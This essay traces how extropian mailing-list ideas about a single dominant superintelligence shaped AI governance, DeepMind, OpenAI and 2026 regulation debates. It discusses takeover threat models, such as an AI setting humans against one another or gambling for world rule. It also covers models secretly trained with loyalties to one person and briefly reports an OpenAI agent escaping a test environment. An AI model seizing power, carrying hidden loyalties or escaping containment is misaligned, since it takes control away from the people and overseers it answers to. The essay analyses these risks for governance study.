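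Similarity between the extropian list's ideas and those in AI governance is weak evidence of influence, because the fear that the first superior machine would rule is older than the list. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes Cade, who argued in 1966 that any major nation led by a superior machine would quickly come to dominate the world. Other nations would have to give control to "mechanical ministers" or submit to a country that already had. Cade expected this to end in "a single supreme central authority". In the novel *Colossus*, published the same year, the United States and the Soviet Union race to build superintelligent computers, and one of the machines takes control of the planet. Both works grew out of the Cold War.

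Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute at the time, also credited the Extropians list with many important ideas that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Goertzel later developed in public. The evidence for this is strongest in Bostrom's case.

### From the singleton to decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom himself brought the idea of the singleton from his 1998 list posts into his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In 2005 he was already using the phrase "a decisive technological advantage". *Superintelligence* turned this into a defined term, "decisive strategic advantage", which a project has if its technology and other strengths are enough for it to achieve complete world domination.

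Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and Sandberg, who came from the same circle, worked there. Dai (2010) noted in *everything-list and the Singularity* that Bostrom sat on the Singularity Institute's advisory board and that the physicist Max Tegmark had just joined it. Bostrom's institute sponsored Less Wrong, a discussion site that Dai described as effectively Yudkowsky's. Tegmark later co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk.

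Bostrom thought that whether one project gains a decisive advantage depends mainly on how long its lead is compared with how long the takeoff lasts. In earlier races the follower was sometimes only months behind, as when the United States launched its first satellite about four months after the Soviet Union. A leader four months ahead would finish a week-long takeoff before anyone else started, but if the takeoff lasted ten years, several projects would be going through it together.

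The table illustrates this with made-up numbers. Every project follows the same path, with its capability growing a thousandfold at a steady exponential rate during takeoff. Each entry shows the highest ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's.

| Length of the lead | Takeoff lasts one week | Takeoff lasts one year | Takeoff lasts ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1,000 | 1.8 | 1.06 |
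| 4 months | 1,000 | 10 | 1.3 |
| 2 years | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4 |

The middle row is close to the measured gap between closed and open models in 2026. A lead of that length matters little in a ten-year takeoff but a great deal in a one-year takeoff. Daniel Kokotajlo made a similar point in his 2019 essay "Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage", which is on the reading list of the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage*. According to the entry, the advantage is relative, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

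A project ten times as capable as one rival would still be far from ruling everyone. According to a calculation in the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on the book, a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to compete with the rest of the world. The AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that even this would give it only a modest fraction of world output, and that after a thousandfold increase it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. He thought governments were more likely to confiscate such a firm's assets than the firm was to steal theirs. He made an exception for a sudden change in what is valuable: if AI research quickly went from a tiny part of the economy to most of it, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources might end up with 90 percent.

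Another member of the group cited the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru as cases of a few hundred men defeating empires of millions. Others replied that the Spanish owed much of their success to disease and local rebels. Kokotajlo answered in a later comment that a machine could find local allies too, perhaps by advising one side in a war between humans. This is a good answer to Christiano's arithmetic, because a party that can turn others against each other does not need to be bigger than all of them combined.

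Bostrom also asked whether the holder of such an advantage would use it. He thought the caution and internal disagreement that restrain a human government, such as the United States during its atomic monopoly, might not restrain a machine. A member of the reading group suggested that a government would refuse a gamble with equal odds of world rule and destruction, while an AI whose goals extended to the rest of the universe might accept it.

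The term spread well beyond his readers. According to *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, much thinking about AI policy now assumes that an actor with a sufficiently superior AI could disarm every opponent. That assumption can mislead, because an AI could also wreck civilization without being able to rule what was left.

### Promising to share before anyone has won

Bostrom proposed a rule for the winner, which he called the common good principle. It holds that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. He wanted developers to commit to it early, before any of them knew who would succeed.

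Bostrom had a further reason to want cooperation. "Racing to the Precipice" (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams that can each go faster by neglecting safety. Danger rises with the number of teams and with how much each would hate to see another win. It can also rise when the teams know more about one another's progress, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to neglect safety. In 1998, Sandberg had recommended openness among the leading players. Judging by the model, sharing methods, which narrows a lead, may be safer than revealing who is ahead.

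The book included a practical version of the principle: a company could promise to share with everyone any profits above an enormous sum, such as a trillion dollars a year. Making the promise would cost almost nothing, since hardly any company expects to earn that much.

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues developed this into *The Windfall Clause* (2020), a report for Bostrom's institute that credits his book. They measured profits as a share of world output, so that the threshold would rise with the economy, and argued that American company law would allow directors to sign the clause. For example, if world output were $120 trillion and a company had to give away half of its profits above 1 percent of that, a profit of $3.2 trillion would mean giving away $1 trillion, or about $120 for every person alive.

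The clause is a good remedy when a company becomes very rich, but only while the company still has to obey the courts. Waiting for profits could also mean acting too late, because a project could gain a decisive advantage before it had sold anything.

In March 2019, OpenAI capped its investors' returns, with the excess going to its nonprofit parent. The arrangement looks like a windfall clause. Bostrom's book could have inspired it, but the 2020 report cannot have, because it came later. OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in 2025.

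### How DeepMind found its investors

Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's three founders, had known this circle for about a decade. He had worked for Goertzel's company Webmind, and the Singularity Institute's Canadian branch had given him a prize for his research. In 2010 he and Demis Hassabis spoke at the institute's conference, the Singularity Summit. The journalist Cade Metz describes in *Genius Makers* (2021) how they used it to meet Peter Thiel, one of the institute's main donors, whose fund became an early investor in DeepMind. Elon Musk also invested, as did Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and another of the institute's donors. Google bought the company in 2014.

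In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding when few people took its goal seriously, and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman had been feuding in public with Yudkowsky's side and may have enjoyed the irony of crediting him, but the meetings and investments are on record.

The circle supplied DeepMind with introductions and early money. There is less evidence that DeepMind took its plans from the list, since Hassabis came to AI through video games and neuroscience, and Legg has credited a book by Kurzweil. The circle also kept no control over the company it had helped to start. DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure, and Google turned them down in 2021.

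### "An AGI dictatorship"

OpenAI began partly as an answer to DeepMind. Two of its founders had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Musk recommended it on Twitter in 2014, and Altman recommended it on his blog in early 2015. In the message that opens *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, dated May 25, 2015, Altman told Musk he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Drexler had reasoned similarly about assemblers and the Soviet Union.

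Musk wrote in 2016 that a DeepMind victory would be very bad news because of the company's "one mind to rule the world philosophy", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*.

By the summer of 2017 the founders were planning how to get ahead themselves. OpenAI (2024) published an email in which Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, told Musk that OpenAI needed to have the best results in AI every year and to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to a new kind of chip. Sutskever thought less than $10 billion of hardware might be enough to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at or above human level. Greg Brockman, another founder, sketched a path from nonprofit research to a company with its own hardware, then to a government project, with "when: ??" beside the last step. Musk had just forwarded an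 article about China's ambitions and warned that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work.

Musk wanted to be chief executive of the proposed company and to own more than half of its shares. On September 20, according to Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Sutskever wrote to him and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. He told Musk that the proposed structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reports that Sutskever also told Musk that, although he had said he did not want such control, the negotiation had shown how much it mattered to him. Sutskever then argued that OpenAI existed to avoid "an AGI dictatorship", in a passage that gives Futurism's *The goal of OpenAI is to make the future good* its title. Musk feared that Hassabis might create such a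 dictatorship, so Sutskever argued that it made no sense to build a company in which Musk could create one.

OpenAI's founders ran into the same problem as the extropians. Den Otter's club would have broken up because no member could trust the others to share, and the founders fell out for the same reason before they had built anything to share. Musk replied that this was the final straw. He left the board in early 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023.

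The record is more reliable because much of the correspondence came out through discovery in the lawsuit between Musk and Altman and then served as evidence in court. The correspondence also corrects the account OpenAI wrote as a party to the case, which presents the quarrel as a reaction to Musk's demands alone. In the same email, the senders told Altman that they had not been able to trust his judgment fully either. Two days later Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between for Musk, reported that Altman had lost a lot of trust in them too, which left the founders without a candidate whom all of them would accept.

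The emails do not show where Sutskever and Brockman got the phrase, and anyone who worries about concentrated power might speak of a dictatorship. Altman and Musk had read Bostrom, which is a documented link between OpenAI and the earlier debate, but this particular argument could have come from a politics textbook.

OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, promised to avoid uses of AGI that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". To reduce the danger of a race, it also said that if a safety-conscious project that shared OpenAI's values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

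The second promise could prevent the race that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled, since a team that intends to help the leader has no reason to cut corners on safety to overtake it. But OpenAI itself would judge whether the rival shared its values and how close it was to building AGI, at the moment when OpenAI had the most to gain from winning. The protection against one-person control was tested in November 2023, when the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, then took him back within five days after nearly all the staff threatened to leave.

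### The decentralists' successors

The ideas of extropians who distrusted any single winner also passed into later work, as directly as Bostrom's did. Christine Peterson, who founded the Foresight Institute with Drexler, wrote *Gaming the Future* (2022) with Allison Duettmann and the computer scientist Mark S. Miller. The proposal for many shields that watch one another, discussed earlier, comes from this book. Miller had written with Drexler in the 1980s about running computers as markets, and gave a talk on computer security as the future of law at an extropian conference in 1997.

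The paper argues that civilization is already a kind of superintelligence, made up of people and institutions that cooperate without sharing goals. It favours adding AIs to this network as new participants over entrusting everything to one mind. It holds that the participants need a way to work together without being able to harm one another.

Miller's answer is capability security. On an ordinary computer, a game usually runs with all of its user's permissions, so it can read the user's letters. Under capability security, the game gets a key only to its own saved scores. It has no way to request the letters, so nobody has to write a rule against reading them or decide whether a request is harmful. Yudkowsky's Sysop would have had to judge every request, while a system of keys needs far less judgment and can be inspected by its owners in advance.

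The method is strongest inside computers, where a designer can decide what each program can access. No designer can control access to air, soil or uranium in the same way. A party with enough machinery could ignore the network and seize the buildings it runs in, so the book's proposal still depends on physical shields and on no participant getting too far ahead.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, reached a similar position by a different route. Ethereum's founding paper cites work on digital money and property by Hal Finney, Wei Dai and Nick Szabo, who all took part in extropian discussions. Szabo had explained his idea of "smart contracts", agreements that software carries out automatically, in the last printed issue of *Extropy*. The citations document Buterin's reading of these writers, though on money and contracts rather than the Singularity.

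In "My Techno-Optimism" (2023), Buterin proposed "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, with the "d" also standing for decentralized. He wanted developers to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software, and to be more careful with those that help attackers. He argued that freedom does best where defense is easy, and gave Switzerland's mountains as an example. Grant had made a similar argument for personal shields in 1997, but there is no evidence that Buterin had read him. Buterin did know the other side of the old debate, since he had given Yudkowsky's institute cryptocurrency worth several million dollars.

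Buterin doubted that many competing AIs would stay in balance, because one might pull ahead of the rest. In January 2025 he suggested an emergency brake that would require large AI chips to receive new digital signatures from several international bodies every week to keep working. The signatures would be valid for all such chips or for none. By withholding them, the bodies could cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two.

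The all-or-nothing rule is clever because it prevents whoever controls the brake from stopping rivals and carrying on alone. It does not cover chips whose makers leave the lock out. It also requires a worldwide authority over the most important machines in the economy, which is very different from a householder with a personal shield. More's reply to Joy left open the problem of stopping dangerous developers, and that problem has pushed one of the best-known decentralists of the 2020s toward a central switch.

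### Taking power without an army, or without trying

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, narrows the question of who might rule to a single country or company. It starts from the fact that coups have always needed many helpers, any of whom may refuse or talk. Suppose, with invented figures, that each helper has a 1 percent chance of exposing the plot. With 1,000 helpers, the plot has almost no chance of staying secret. If AI can do the work of all but ten of them, that chance rises to 90 percent.

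The report describes three ways in which AI could make this possible. A head of state might openly replace soldiers and officials with systems that obey the leader instead of the law. Someone inside a company might secretly train a model to be loyal to them, and if that model helps to build later ones, it could pass the loyalty on. Or a small group might keep the best systems for planning, hacking or weapons design to itself. The report recommends that developers train models to refuse to help with coups, that independent experts check the models for hidden loyalties, and that no one person have access to the most powerful systems without oversight.

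Shulman's government of loyal copies was an early version of this argument. There is also a documented connection, since Finnveden had written a paper with Shulman in 2022 on how advanced AI might make institutions last for a very long time. The newer work improves on Shulman's blog comments because it covers who could give the orders and at what stage someone could stop them. It also does not depend on a hard takeoff. A lead of a few months over the public and the courts of one country might be enough, even if foreign rivals were close behind.

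*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could lose power without any single winner taking it. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI takes over these roles one at a time, each step may benefit those who take it, and no one has to plan the result. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages has a reason to keep its people healthy and educated. That reason weakens if the revenue comes from a few AI companies instead, much as some oil states depend little on their citizens' work.

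Drexler had feared something similar under tyrants, but Kulveit and colleagues think ordinary competition could bring it about in a democracy. People might use their votes and property to resist while they still have influence, and Hanson would add that owners of capital could meanwhile grow rich. Still, if Kulveit and colleagues are right, preventing anyone from winning the race would not be enough to keep people in charge, which is awkward for both sides of the extropian debate.

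### The leaders of the race ask for limits

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of AI development within nine hours on a single Saturday in September 2026. Revell (2026), in *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future*, reported that Altman named losing control of AI and concentrating too much power as two dangers that could derail progress.

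In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that work on preventing risks needed time to catch up with the models' abilities. A sequel in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside the companies, limits on how fast AI may improve AI, and controls on the overall pace. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), two of the law's strongest measures are that a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that the government might be able to block training or releases.

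The wait would slow development more as AI did more of the research. If a company needs six months to build each model, a 90-day wait lengthens the cycle to nine months and cuts the pace by a third. If AI shortens the work to one month, the same wait lengthens the cycle to four months and cuts the pace by three quarters. The wait would therefore restrain the runaway feedback that Yudkowsky described in 1998 more than it would a slow takeoff.

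With the best open-weight models about three months behind, a company that paused alone for 90 days could lose most of its lead over them. Vinge expected this kind of competition to defeat every restraint. Amodei accepts part of that argument. He calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also admits to a tension in his company's strategy, since a leading company can do more to move others toward safer practices, but being ahead speeds up the whole field.

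Altman and Brockman made their own proposal on November 30. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as a series of shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. A company could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were good enough. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew. The proposal would measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of eight is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so a lower score means better prediction.

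Their statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, says that competition drives progress and "helps prevent a concentration of power". Limits on the leader would help keep competitors close, but only if someone enforced them. Constantin notes that the proposal does not set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance, or specify what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI says it paused work on its most capable models in September after one of its agents escaped from a test environment. It adds that the pause had "a real competitive cost", which is a reason to doubt that companies will keep pausing voluntarily.

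VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, took these appeals as a confession that the companies do not trust themselves to control what they are making. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. In October he had attacked a draft law that he attributed to Anthropic. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he objected that its threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> training operations would eventually cover ordinary startups as well as the leading companies.

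Sacks has a point about the threshold. A fixed one covers more companies every year as computing gets cheaper, and a large company can pay for audits that would ruin a small one. A threshold that rose with the computing used for the most advanced models would answer this objection. His wider charge is harder to judge, because a rule can benefit Anthropic and still be needed. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, favors regulation but shares some of Sacks's suspicion, noting that Amodei's company is winning the race it wants to slow. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, also thinks that Trump is wrong to reject regulation and that Anthropic and OpenAI should not design it.

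Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rather have the companies slow down without asking for anything in return, and let people sue them for harm. This is close to the extropians' preference for private law over regulators. Lawsuits give companies a reason to avoid harm that they can pay for afterward, but they do not deter anyone who expects to be beyond the reach of the courts, which is the case the extropians were debating.

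Amodei's plan has the opposite weakness. A government that could block every private project and run its own would be in the position of Drexler's leading force. Davidson and colleagues also list heads of state among the people most able to carry out a coup. The plan therefore needs limits on the government as well as on the companies.

### Did these movements cause the race?

In "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024), Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher, blame the race to build AGI on transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism and four related movements, including effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these movements inherited ideas from twentieth-century eugenics. In their view, companies that warn about superintelligence and companies that rush toward it share the same utopian goal. They would prefer engineers to build systems for specific tasks,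 because people can test these properly.

They are largely right about people and money. The links through Legg, Thiel, Tallinn, Musk and Altman are all documented, and Tallinn later led Anthropic's first large round of investment. Few companies set out to build AGI in 2010, and the two best known of the next decade drew on this circle for investors or for their founding purpose.

The argument about eugenics explains the race less well. Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism", was president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Bostrom made a racist statement about intelligence on the Extropians list in the 1990s and apologized for it in 2023. These facts belong in any history of the movement, but they do not show that such beliefs led anyone to found a company or buy chips. In 2023, when Torres was developing the idea, James Hughes and Eli Sennesh objected that it treated people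 with opposed politics as a single conspiracy. Hughes's own quarrel with the extropians is good evidence for their objection.

Commercial motives explain much of what the movements do not. Google had its own large AI laboratory by 2011 and later produced the transformer. It had ordinary business reasons to improve search, translation and advertising. The sums in OpenAI's emails also suggest commercial pressure. The founders gave up on a pure nonprofit because they needed billions of dollars, and investors who supply that much usually expect a return.

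The belief that competition prevents concentrated power is at least as old as American antitrust law, which dates from 1890. Fears of a decisive lead have an independent source in the nuclear age, as Cade's book shows. In "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024), Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead in AI, even a temporary one, and then offer to share the benefits with countries that joined it. The proposal closely resembles Drexler's leading force, but in a footnote Amodei credits a forthcoming paper from RAND, a research organization that began by advising the US Air Force.

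Without the extropians and their successors, companies would probably still have built large language models, since the methods and the customers came from elsewhere. But DeepMind might have had trouble finding its first investors, and OpenAI might not have existed to compete with it, so the race could have started later and with different companies. The leaders of those companies would also have had fewer ready-made arguments that whoever finished first might rule everyone else.
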